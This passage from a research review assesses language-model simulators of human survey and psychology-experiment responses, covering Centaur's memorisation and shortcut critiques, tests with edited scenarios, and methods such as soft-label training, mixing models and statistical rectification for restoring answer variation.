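Part of this improvement is automatic. A model that sees only the text predicts the same rating for every annotator, so some of its predictions must be wrong when annotators disagree. Any input that differs between annotators would let the predictions vary. The gains in predicting individual ratings show that the model also used the ID to match different ratings to the right people. But some of what it learned may be annotators' carelessness, since someone who always clicks the middle option is easy to predict.

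Demographic groups may still differ in their average ratings despite these results, because such differences can be small compared with the disagreement within each group. The results may also depend on the dataset, since Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions while ID numbers made them worse.

### Changing the raters and the voting rule

Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, with about three people rating each reply, and used them to train seven small open models with DPO. They found average differences between groups of raters. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness.

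Models trained separately on the ratings of different groups behaved slightly differently. On scales from 0 to 1, toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

The method of combining the ratings made a bigger difference. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity compared with the untrained models, and a larger reduction is better.

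| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the methods also used different amounts of training data. The dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies, and annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies. Requiring unanimity would therefore have left only about 260 replies, which could explain why that method did poorly even if disagreement contains no useful information.

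Like majority voting, averaging leaves one label per reply and hides disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come from using all the raters' scores, even if the labels don't show that they disagreed. With about three raters and a five-point scale, many votes must end in a tie. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater.

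These scores also don't show whether a model can predict human disagreement. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity and emotional awareness of the trained models' replies, and its ratings agreed with two human experts' ratings 85% of the time in a check of 50 replies. If it rates emotional awareness more like liberals than like conservatives, a model trained on liberals' ratings will score higher than one trained on conservatives' ratings, even if both learned their own raters' preferences equally well.

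## Testing for memorisation

In the annotation experiments, ID numbers greatly improved predictions for annotators seen in training and did almost nothing for new ones. ID numbers would therefore suit a developer who wants to predict more ratings from the same people. But a test that included only those people would mislead a developer who wants to predict ratings from new annotators.

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that a Republican survey respondent from Texas opposes a carbon tax. An article about the survey may have been in the data used for pre-training, the stage when a model learns from ordinary text. The respondent's answer may have been in the fine-tuning data. The simulator may have learned only that most people in the survey oppose the tax. Or it may have learned how party relates to views on environmental taxes, a rule that would also help with a question that was not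 in its training data.

The table shows how a model that relied on just one of these would do on three tests, assuming that results for the training items are also public. A model passes a test if it predicts people's answers clearly better than a uniform guess would.

| What the model relies on | New people, training items | New items, published results | New items, unpublished results |
|---|---|---|---|
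| Published results from pre-training | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Answers of training respondents | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Usual answer to each training item | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A rule that carries over | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Testing a model on new people's answers to the training items distinguishes memory of the original respondents from the other possibilities in the table. New items with published results distinguish a model that knows only the usual answers to the training items from one that has learned a general rule or memorised published results. To tell whether the model has learned a rule or memorised the results, a researcher needs results that it cannot have read.

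A real simulator probably combines all four, so the size of the drop from one test to the next is more informative than a pass or a fail.

### Socrates on familiar and new studies

Ahn and colleagues compared the de-meaned R² of Kolluri and colleagues' Socrates models on familiar and new studies.

| Model | 170 training studies | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 7.57% | 0.73% |
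| Socrates after direct preference optimization (DPO) | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without training on these studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

GPT-4o-mini did about equally well on the training and held-out studies, so the held-out studies don't seem to be harder. The SFT model scored five times as high as GPT-4o-mini on the training studies, but less than half as high as GPT-4o-mini on the held-out studies. The DPO model's advantage also disappeared on the held-out studies. What the two models had learned about individuals helped little in new experiments.

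These scores don't show whether the models memorised particular respondents or learned how age or party relates to the answers in one experiment. Scoring the models' predictions of how new respondents in the training studies differ from the average would separate these explanations. Kolluri and colleagues found that training improved predictions for such respondents, but they measured accuracy, which also rises when a model learns each item's usual answer.

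More accurate item means could explain some of the difference between familiar and new studies. De-meaned R² penalizes uneven errors in a model's item means, and Socrates probably made fewer of these errors on studies it had trained on. But removing this penalty raised GPT-4.1's score in the megastudy only slightly, so the penalty is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop. The untuned Qwen model that Kolluri and colleagues started from would have been a better comparison than GPT-4o-mini, which has a different training history.

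The improvement in distributions on the held-out studies remains valid. A model can achieve it without telling people apart, for example by learning how widely people spread their answers over a seven-point scale. Ahn and colleagues scored answers that they generated from Socrates at temperature zero, so their test doesn't measure the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

Qwen's pre-training data may include text about some of the held-out experiments, because their materials and data are public. But the untuned Qwen was trained on the same text, so recall could explain the fine-tuned model's improvement over it only if fine-tuning made that text easier for the model to use.

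### How Centaur's developers tested it

The best-known dispute about memorisation concerns Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the same set of 160 psychology experiments that Oh and Gobet later used. Each prompt contains the instructions for one person's session, followed by what the person saw, chose and received on every trial. The training loss is computed only on the choices.

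When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes the person's real choices up to that point. These are its only information about the person, so it has no persona in the usual sense.

Binz and colleagues trained their model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They then tested it on three tasks, each further from the training data than the last. The first was a version of a training task in which people fly to planets in search of treasure, but with magic carpets instead of spaceships. The second was a game with three options, which resembles a two-option game in the training data. The third was a set of logical reasoning questions based on a law school entrance exam, and the training data contained no logical reasoning.

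The table gives the cross-entropy, where lower is better. The cognitive models are sets of equations that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

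A cross-entropy of 0.44 means a model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% at 0.58. Centaur also beat Llama on six other experiments, although one of the differences was not statistically significant.

Centaur was not trained on data from the people in the first row of results, so memory of individual respondents cannot be the main explanation. The magic-carpet test differs only slightly from the training data, since it uses the same task with a different story, while the logical reasoning test differs much more.

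Publication dates cannot rule out recall from pre-training for any of the three new tasks, because all of them were published between 2020 and 2022, before Llama 3.1 came out. The untuned Llama is again the best control, since it was pre-trained on the same text, and it predicted people less well.

### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur understands the tasks or exploits patterns in the answers. They altered the prompts for the four tasks on which it best matched human behavior. One version left out the instructions but kept the record of trials. Another kept only the keys the person had pressed. The third kept the trials but replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

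Without instructions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also did so when instructed to output J, although following that instruction should have ruined its predictions. When given only the key presses, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and doesn't truly understand instructions.

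The test with the letter J is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. In one of the tasks, people press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. The altered prompt tells the model to output J but also shows a person who sometimes presses I. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, and a good predictor would give that person's choices more weight than the instruction. Although ignoring the instruction is a serious flaw in an assistant, it doesn't show that a simulator such as Centaur has memorised its answers.

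Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it used some of the information they had removed.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) trace much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to the order of people's choices. Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than them when it couldn't see earlier choices.

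An appendix by Binz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later payments, they had Centaur predict each choice without showing it the earlier ones. Centaur then lost its advantage and only matched the cognitive models.

But earlier choices can also show that a person avoids risks or prefers quick rewards. A model needs this kind of information to tell people apart, so using it isn't necessarily a shortcut. The cognitive models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for all participants, whereas researchers normally fit such models to each person. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from adapting to individuals, and some from predicting simple habits such as pressing the same key twice.

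### Which parts of the prompt matter

Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of these tests on 27 experiments. They used eight of their own smaller models, so their results may not apply to Centaur itself. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived each change to the prompt:

retention = (chance cross-entropy − cross-entropy with altered prompt) ÷ (chance cross-entropy − cross-entropy with original prompt)

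With two options, the chance cross-entropy is 0.69. If altering the prompt raised a model's cross-entropy from 0.45 to 0.60, its advantage over chance would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, a retention of about 38%.

| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, vague descriptions of what people saw and received | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

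Like Liu and Ding, Oh and Gobet found that removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse. Replacing the details of each trial with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" made them much worse, to below chance. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend on what participants saw and were told, and that earlier choices alone are not enough. Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two tasks they had examined with earlier choices alone, but not on average across the 27 tasks.

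A model that only lacked information could score zero by spreading its probability evenly. The negative scores mean that the model made confident mistakes, perhaps because it had never seen such vague prompts in training. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar prompts. Training a new model on the vague prompts would show how much a predictor can learn from earlier choices alone.

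Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. Shuffling changed the predictions in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer, but hardly changed them in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, since order carries no information there. A model that had only learned to continue sequences of key presses would be unlikely to behave this way.

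### Theory, and the lack of a reply

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but question what follows from that. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had put the model through severe tests and that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. They add that even a model that passed such tests might not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that people did not produce. These objections matter for a theory of the mind, but a simulator can be useful without explaining behavior, as long as its predictions hold up on new tasks.

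Centaur's developers don't appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not respond to its questions about Liu and Ding's work before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the critics had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider research program. When the model came out, Binz said other researchers needed to validate it, according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. He has also helped some of the researchers who tested it, including Oh and Gobet.

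### Predicting the next choice or a whole session

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still be unable to behave like a person on its own. Suppose someone plays 100 trials of a game with two slot machines, where the first pays out more often until trial 50 and the second pays out more often after that. The person chooses the first machine for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts that the person will repeat their previous choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if the rule is used to generate all the choices after the first, it never switches machines.

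Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran this game with Centaur. Centaur predicted a learner's choices better than untuned Llama did, but when it played from its own earlier choices, it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The learner in the prediction test was a simple computer model, so the prediction result doesn't directly concern people.

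Their second game came from Centaur's training data and did use human records. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but didn't show this pattern when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had run the same game and found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Players can earn similar amounts with different patterns of choices, but the two findings on exploration are harder to reconcile.

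Centaur did worse than a cognitive model on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, both at predicting people's choices and at playing the test itself. It often kept using an old rule after the rule had changed, or abandoned a rule that still worked.

A survey simulator could have the same problem if its prompt includes a respondent's real answers to earlier questions in the same questionnaire. Those answers won't exist when a researcher wants to simulate the questionnaire before anyone has filled it in.

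### Changing the meaning but not the words

If a simulator relies on familiar wording, a small edit that changes the meaning should affect people's answers more than the simulator's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made such edits to 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the edited scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

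One original scenario describes someone who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the edited version changes to "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People also rated a campaign to release prisoners far lower when the prisoners had been rightfully convicted, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two versions again hardly differed.

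The table shows the average size of the change across all 30 scenarios, and the correlation between each model's ratings and the human ones.

| Rater | Average change | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

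When the scenarios were edited, Centaur's ratings changed only slightly more than half as much as people's did. Llama's ratings changed by nearly the same amount as Centaur's, so Centaur's training on human choices made almost no difference. Centaur's ratings of the original scenarios had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of the edited ones, almost as high as the 0.61 for its ratings of the edited scenarios.

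Some of the comparisons are uncertain because there were only 30 scenarios. The correlation between ratings of the original and edited scenarios was 0.54 for people and 0.83 for Centaur, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate test did show that the edits affected Centaur and people differently.

The experiment also can't establish that the models had memorised the scenarios. A model that tends to miss single-word changes would make the same mistakes. Testing the models on newly written pairs of scenarios would help, because memorisation couldn't explain failures on those. All four models are old, and newer ones may well handle the edits correctly.

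Researchers can also reverse the test by changing the words and keeping the meaning. People's answers should then stay about the same, and so should a good simulator's.

### Recall probes and what they miss

A more direct way to look for memorisation is to check whether a model can reproduce the test material. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of 37 models, includes this check for a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey. The models reproduced at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and those that recalled more did not match the human data any better.

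This is good evidence that the models weren't reproducing the questionnaire from memory, but it can't rule out other kinds of memorisation. A model might have memorised an item in English or in a paraphrase, or might reproduce it only in response to a different prompt. It might also have learned how people answered without memorising the exact question. The survey's results come from a published master's thesis, and its main questionnaires are international. English-language research describes which of their items belong together and how the scales relate to one another, although the audit assumes that models can't exploit this structure from English text.

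The lack of correlation between recall and performance is also weak evidence against memorisation. If every model recalls between 0% and 4.7% of the items, recall varies too little across models for the correlation to be informative.

Binz and colleagues used a different probe, called LogProber, on the experiments in Psych-101. It tracks a text's cumulative log-probability word by word. If a model has memorized the text, it can predict the rest almost perfectly after a few words, so the curve flattens early. They found no sign of this in any experiment. But they had written the transcripts themselves, so Llama could have been trained on the original papers without having seen most of this wording.

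Psych-101 is now public, so newer models may have been trained on its transcripts. Binz and colleagues put the test portion behind an access request, which makes accidental training on it less likely.

Testing a model on data from after its training text ended guards against memorisation better than probing for memorised answers does. GPT-3, for example, predicted votes in an election held after its training text ended. Registering predictions before a survey begins, as the Baltimore researchers did, gives even stronger protection.

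### Checks to run

A developer can run these checks in order, beginning with those that need no new human data:

1. Find out when the results for each test item became public and when the model's pre-training text ended. Run a recall probe as well, but don't treat a clean result as proof that the model hasn't seen the results.
2. Score the model before and after fine-tuning on the same items. A high score before fine-tuning may come from pre-training recall.
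3. Test new people in the training studies, and then new people in new studies. Report a distributional score and de-meaned R² for both, next to the item-mean baseline.
4. Give the model another person's persona or earlier answers. If its predictions for the original person remain just as accurate, it isn't using information about that person.
5. If the simulator will have to answer a whole questionnaire, let it continue from its own answers and compare the complete set with human ones.
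6. Edit some items to change their meaning, collect new human answers, and compare the changes item by item.
7. Register predictions for a survey that hasn't started yet, then score them when the answers arrive.

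## Methods for restoring variation

A simulator can pass all of these checks and still give answers that vary too little. Developers can try to restore variation during training, by changing the answers the simulator learns from, or afterwards, by changing the prompt or processing the output. Most of these methods make the answers more varied, but few add information about who holds which opinion.

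| Repair | Human data needed | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Pool similar people's answers | One answer per person and question | Distributions |
| Train on several answers per prompt | Many answers to each prompt | Distributions |
| Mix in another model's answers | A sample for choosing the mix | Spread |
| Ask for percentages | None | Distributions |
| Correct estimates statistically | New answers to the target question | Averages and shares |
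| Add a person's earlier answers | Earlier answers from everyone simulated | Individual predictions |
| Reword the prompt | A sample for checking the result | Depends on the model |

### Pooling similar people's answers

When a dataset has only one answer for each persona and question, a flexible model can become certain of every recorded answer. Wang and colleagues designed Subjectivity-Adaptive soft-Label Training (SALT) to prevent this. A soft label is a training target that gives several answers some probability. SALT builds one for each person in five steps:

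1. Group the training examples by question, so that everyone in a group chose from the same options.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each persona into a list of numbers, so that similar personas lie close together.
3. For each person, find everyone within a certain radius and calculate the shares of their recorded answers. If six of ten neighbors disagree with the road charge, three are unsure and one agrees, the soft label is 60/30/10.
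4. Train the simulator to match these shares, using the forward KL divergence.
5. Every 30 training steps, recalculate each radius from the model's current predictions and update the soft labels.

The radius depends on the effective number of answers, which is the square of the sum of the square roots of the predicted probabilities. This number is 1 when one answer has a probability of 100%, 3 when three answers are equally likely, and about 2.7 when their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. In Wang and colleagues' data, raising the number from 1 to 2.7 widens the radius by only 3%. But because personas vary along 28 dimensions, the wider radius in theory takes in about 2.5 times as many neighbors.

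A larger pool gives more stable shares but also includes people who are less alike. For a 60/30/10 neighborhood, the theoretical upper bound on average sampling error, measured as total variation distance, is 0.16 with 25 neighbors and 0.08 with 100. Suppose 80% of cyclists and 10% of drivers support the road charge. If a cyclist's neighborhood contains five cyclists and 15 drivers, the soft label will show about 28% support. Adding more people in the same proportions would make that figure more stable but no more accurate for cyclists.

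To test SALT, Wang and colleagues built SubjSim, the dataset in which 193 people divided balls among the options of 100 questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on the favorite options of about 165 people and tested it on the ball distributions of the other 28. The table compares SALT with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and three simpler ways of pooling answers. Lower scores are better.

| Training target | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
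|---|---|---|
| The person's favorite option (SFT) | 1.287 | 0.395 |
| Shares among everyone who answered the question | 0.388 | 0.307 |
| Shares among the three nearest neighbors | 0.365 | 0.308 |
| Shares within a fixed radius | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Shares within an adaptive radius (SALT) | 0.288 | 0.272 |

SALT reduced the KL divergence by 77.6% compared with SFT. Pooling everyone's answers to a question achieved 90% of that reduction, even though it gives every person the same target, so the model can't learn to tell people apart. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how opinions on each question are distributed. Pooling only similar people's answers helped further, and adapting the radius added a little more.

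Total variation distance, which is less sensitive than KL divergence to near-zero probabilities, fell by only 31%. SALT helped most on questions where people spread their balls widely. On the third of questions with the clearest favorites, it had a higher total variation distance than SFT.

Pooling also can't restore the uncertainty lost when only each person's favorite option is recorded. If everyone in a neighborhood leans 60/40 towards the same option, their recorded answers are identical, so the soft label is 100/0.

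Distribution Shift Alignment, which had worked well on large surveys, did worse than SFT on SubjSim, with a KL divergence of 3.39. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its broad demographic groups, but that can't be the whole explanation, because pooling everyone into one group did far better. With only 165 people in the training data, some demographic groups may have been too small to give reliable response shares.

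SALT needs no extra human answers, but it does need several people to have answered the same question. Each pass through the data takes about 35 minutes, compared with 31 for SFT. The test covered new people but not new questions, and most participants were young and university-educated.

### Several human answers to the same prompt

A developer who can collect many answers to each prompt doesn't have to guess which people are similar. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested this with a task where people read the start of a passage and guess the next word. Their data contain 2,687 prompts with about 40 human guesses each.

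GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained directly on the share of people who guessed each word. For Mistral-7B, a chat model, each prompt was repeated once for every human guess. The table gives the total variation distance between human and model guesses on passages kept out of training.

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passage's actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
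| The most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human guesses compared | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses gave the best result for both models, although for GPT-2 it was barely better than training on the most common guess. Mistral appears to have closed 85% of its gap to the human reference, but the true share is probably smaller. The human reference of 0.443 comes from comparing two halves of the human guesses, with about 20 in each, while the model comparisons use about 40 on each side. Smaller samples differ more by chance, so a perfect model should score below 0.443.

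Extra answers are expensive, but a moderate number may be enough. When Groot and colleagues varied the number of guesses per prompt for GPT-2, 16 guesses brought a substantial improvement. As a side effect, training for variety made Mistral worse at questions with a single correct answer.

The method treats all the guesses as draws from one distribution and gives the model no personas, so it can improve distributional fidelity but not individual fidelity. A survey developer could add personas to the prompts, but would again have few answers for each persona.

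*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) extends this kind of training to general post-training. The training data cover more than 90 tasks that each have many valid answers, ranging from human preferences to random numbers. The resulting models often matched distributions in held-out datasets better than ordinary pretrained or chat models. They also adapted better to examples in the prompt, which could help a developer who has a few human answers but lacks the resources to fine-tune.

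### Mixing in another model's answers

Ziaei tried to restore variation to the survey-trained Tulu model's answers without further training. For each simulated respondent, the software used Tulu's answer with 95% probability and otherwise an answer from Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no survey training. On 8,005 test pairs, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy also fell, from 58.3% to 57.0%. In Nigeria, the spread ratio rose from 0.13 to only 0.36.

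Ziaei concludes that mixing can't recover the rest of Nigeria's spread, but the country results cover only a 5% share of Qwen answers. Larger shares had a much stronger effect on the 1,995 pairs that Ziaei used to choose the mix:

| Share of answers from Tulu | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 55.6% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 53.1% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
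| 50% | 45.9% | 0.70 | 0.98 |

An equal mix almost restored the average human spread, but it was much less accurate than Tulu alone and matched the human distributions less well. The extra variation was therefore largely unlike the variation in human judgments.

A few wrong answers can raise the spread ratio a lot. On the wife-beating question, Tulu answered 1 for everyone, while real Nigerians' answers had a standard deviation of 1.99. If Tulu had answered 6 for 5% of the simulated Nigerians, the standard deviation would be 1.09 and the spread ratio 0.55, even if the real people in that 5% had all answered 1. Qwen answered this question correctly only 18.5% of the time, so some of the recovered spread probably comes from such errors.

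### What random noise does

Random noise can repair the spread completely without adding any information about people. Suppose a simulator predicts 3 for four people, and a developer tosses a coin for each person to decide whether to add or subtract a point:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Original prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
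| Prediction with noise | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The noisy predictions have the same distribution as the real answers. Those for Ana and Dev are correct only by chance, and another round of coin tosses could match Ben and Chloe instead. The correlation between the noisy predictions and the real answers is 0, the average error is still one point, and the average squared error has doubled from 1 to 2.

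If the original predictions contain some information about individuals, adding noise hides part of it. Raising the spread ratio to 1 with independent noise multiplies the predictions' correlation with people's answers by the original spread ratio. For a simulator with a spread ratio of 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 would fall to 0.2, and the de-meaned R² would fall from 16% to 4%. Raising the temperature has a similar effect when it only makes the draws more random.

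### Asking for percentages

Chat models can often describe disagreement that their individual answers don't show, so a developer can ask a model for the distribution of answers and draw simulated answers from it. Ziaei tested this with GPT-4o on 2,130 respondent-question pairs. Another test used a prompt to answer as one randomly chosen person who fits the profile, rather than as the most typical one.

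| Prompt | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Answer as a randomly chosen person | 45.2% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| State percentages, then draw an answer | 39.5% | 0.57 | 1.34 |

Asking the model to answer as a random person lowered accuracy by six points and restored little of the variation. Asking it for the percentage of people who would give each answer improved the match to the human distributions, but produced more variation than the human answers had and lowered accuracy by 12 points. Some of that loss came from drawing answers at random, which usually lowers accuracy.

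The method worked well on the wife-beating question, where the spread ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. On the importance of family, where people largely agree, the ratio rose from 0 to 2.02, or about twice the human spread. Small errors in the stated percentages can cause this excess. For example, if 90% of people choose the first of four options and 10% the second, a stated distribution of 80/15/4/1 has nearly twice the human standard deviation.

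Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit for whole groups when models stated a distribution of answers instead of giving a single answer. On the General Social Survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. The same models still predicted individuals less accurately than simple baselines did.

This repair needs no human data or training, so it is sensible to try early. If the researcher needs only the shares for a group, drawing individual answers from the stated distribution adds noise. Ziaei did not try the method on the survey-trained models, so it may not recover variation that fine-tuning has removed.

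### Correcting estimates with new human answers

A researcher who can survey some people about the target question can use their answers to correct the simulator's estimate. Statisticians call this rectification. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a version that can be written as

corrected average = human average + λ × (average prediction for everyone else − average prediction for the people surveyed)

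The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the simulator's predictions get. Suppose 100 people give an average answer of 3.2, and the simulator predicts an average of 3.7 for them and 3.8 for everyone else. Its prediction is half a point too high for the people surveyed, but this error cancels out if it is equally large for everyone else. This leaves the prediction that everyone else would answer 0.1 higher than the people surveyed. The corrected average is 3.3 with λ at 1, 3.23 with λ at 0.3, and the human average of 3.2 with λ at 0.

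The correction makes the estimate more precise only if the simulator can partly tell people apart. With many unsurveyed people and the best choice of λ, the gain is

gain in effective sample size = ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between real and predicted answers across people. A correlation of 0.2, the average in the digital-twin megastudy, would make 100 human answers worth about 104. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth 133.

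Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on daily calorie intake in a US health survey and on two Pew questions about living standards and the Supreme Court. They used 100 human answers for each correction. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the true value.

| Simulator | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
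| Prompted with a summary of earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on Suh and colleagues' survey data | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Correction removed most of the error, mainly because it used 100 human answers. The chosen λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates stayed close to the human averages. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, the estimates became less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone. The largest gain in effective sample size for any method and question was 14%, equivalent to 14 more interviews for every 100 conducted.

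Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. On the calorie question, the error was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Larger fine-tuning shares made the estimate more efficient on average, but less accurate and less predictable.

The answers used to train the model must be separate from those used to correct its predictions. If the model has memorized its training answers, it predicts them perfectly, and there is no error for the correction to remove. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this algebraically and compares prompting, fine-tuning and correction using the same 74 people from a South Korean survey, in which 1,466 respondents rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19.

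Correcting a simulator with a small human sample can make its estimates more accurate or less accurate. The human average rating of the false claims was 2.04. Correction improved the most biased simulator's average, moving it from 1.77 to 2.12, but worsened another's, moving it from 2.02 to 2.11. All four prompted simulators ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, probably because the corrected estimates mostly reflected the 74 people surveyed.

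A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for a subgroup. In the health survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

A researcher could use rectification to estimate disagreement by correcting the share of people who chose each option, one option at a time. It doesn't make the simulated answers more varied or improve any individual prediction.

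Fine-tuning on the same 74 people's answers changed the simulated individuals' answers, but the result depended on how the model gave its ratings. Choi and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B to write its ratings and another to choose them through a small added classifier. They scored how well each person distinguished true claims from false ones. The writing version's scores had a Wasserstein distance of 0.63 from the human distribution and a correlation of 0.17 with people's real scores. For the classifier version, the distance was 0.17 and the correlation was 0.37. The classifier matched both the human distribution and individual people more closely, although each version was trained only once. A version that was only prompted, and rated one claim at a time, reached a correlation of 0.31 without any of the 74 people's answers.

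### Adding a person's earlier answers

Predicting individuals better usually requires more information about them, and their earlier answers on related subjects are among the best sources. Krsteski and colleagues had a language model summarize each person's earlier answers and added the summary to the persona.

On the calorie question, the summaries raised the average gain in effective sample size from 6% to 14%. By the formula above, this means the correlation across people rose from about 0.24 to 0.35. But the average error for individuals also rose, from 1,257 to 1,418 calories, and the average person ate only 1,766 calories a day. The summaries seem to have helped the models rank people while making the predicted amounts worse. Fine-tuning on the earlier answers reduced the error to 815 calories, which is still large.

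Even very detailed personas would leave some of this error, because people eat different amounts from day to day. Krsteski and colleagues show that older women with the same demographic profile and similar weights reported eating anywhere from about 500 to 2,500 calories. A summary of past meals can help tell these women apart but can't predict an unusually large dinner.

This method is practical for survey panels that question the same people repeatedly. For a new population, someone has to collect the earlier answers first, which may cost as much as asking the target question directly. Detailed records also create privacy risks, especially if a company runs the model.

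### Rewording the prompt

Changing how the prompt presents the same facts requires almost no extra resources, but it can improve one kind of fidelity and harm another. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports a test in which GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used six facts about each of 340 Americans to predict their answers to two questions about vaccines. The six prompts differed in where they mentioned the person's political party and in whether they had a casual style or looked like a formal survey record.

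The researchers measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − mean squared error ÷ (variance of human answers + variance of predictions + squared difference in means)

Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but only seven of the increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Listing the facts as separate fields helped more than the formal wording did. Most of the clear changes in the distributions were also improvements.

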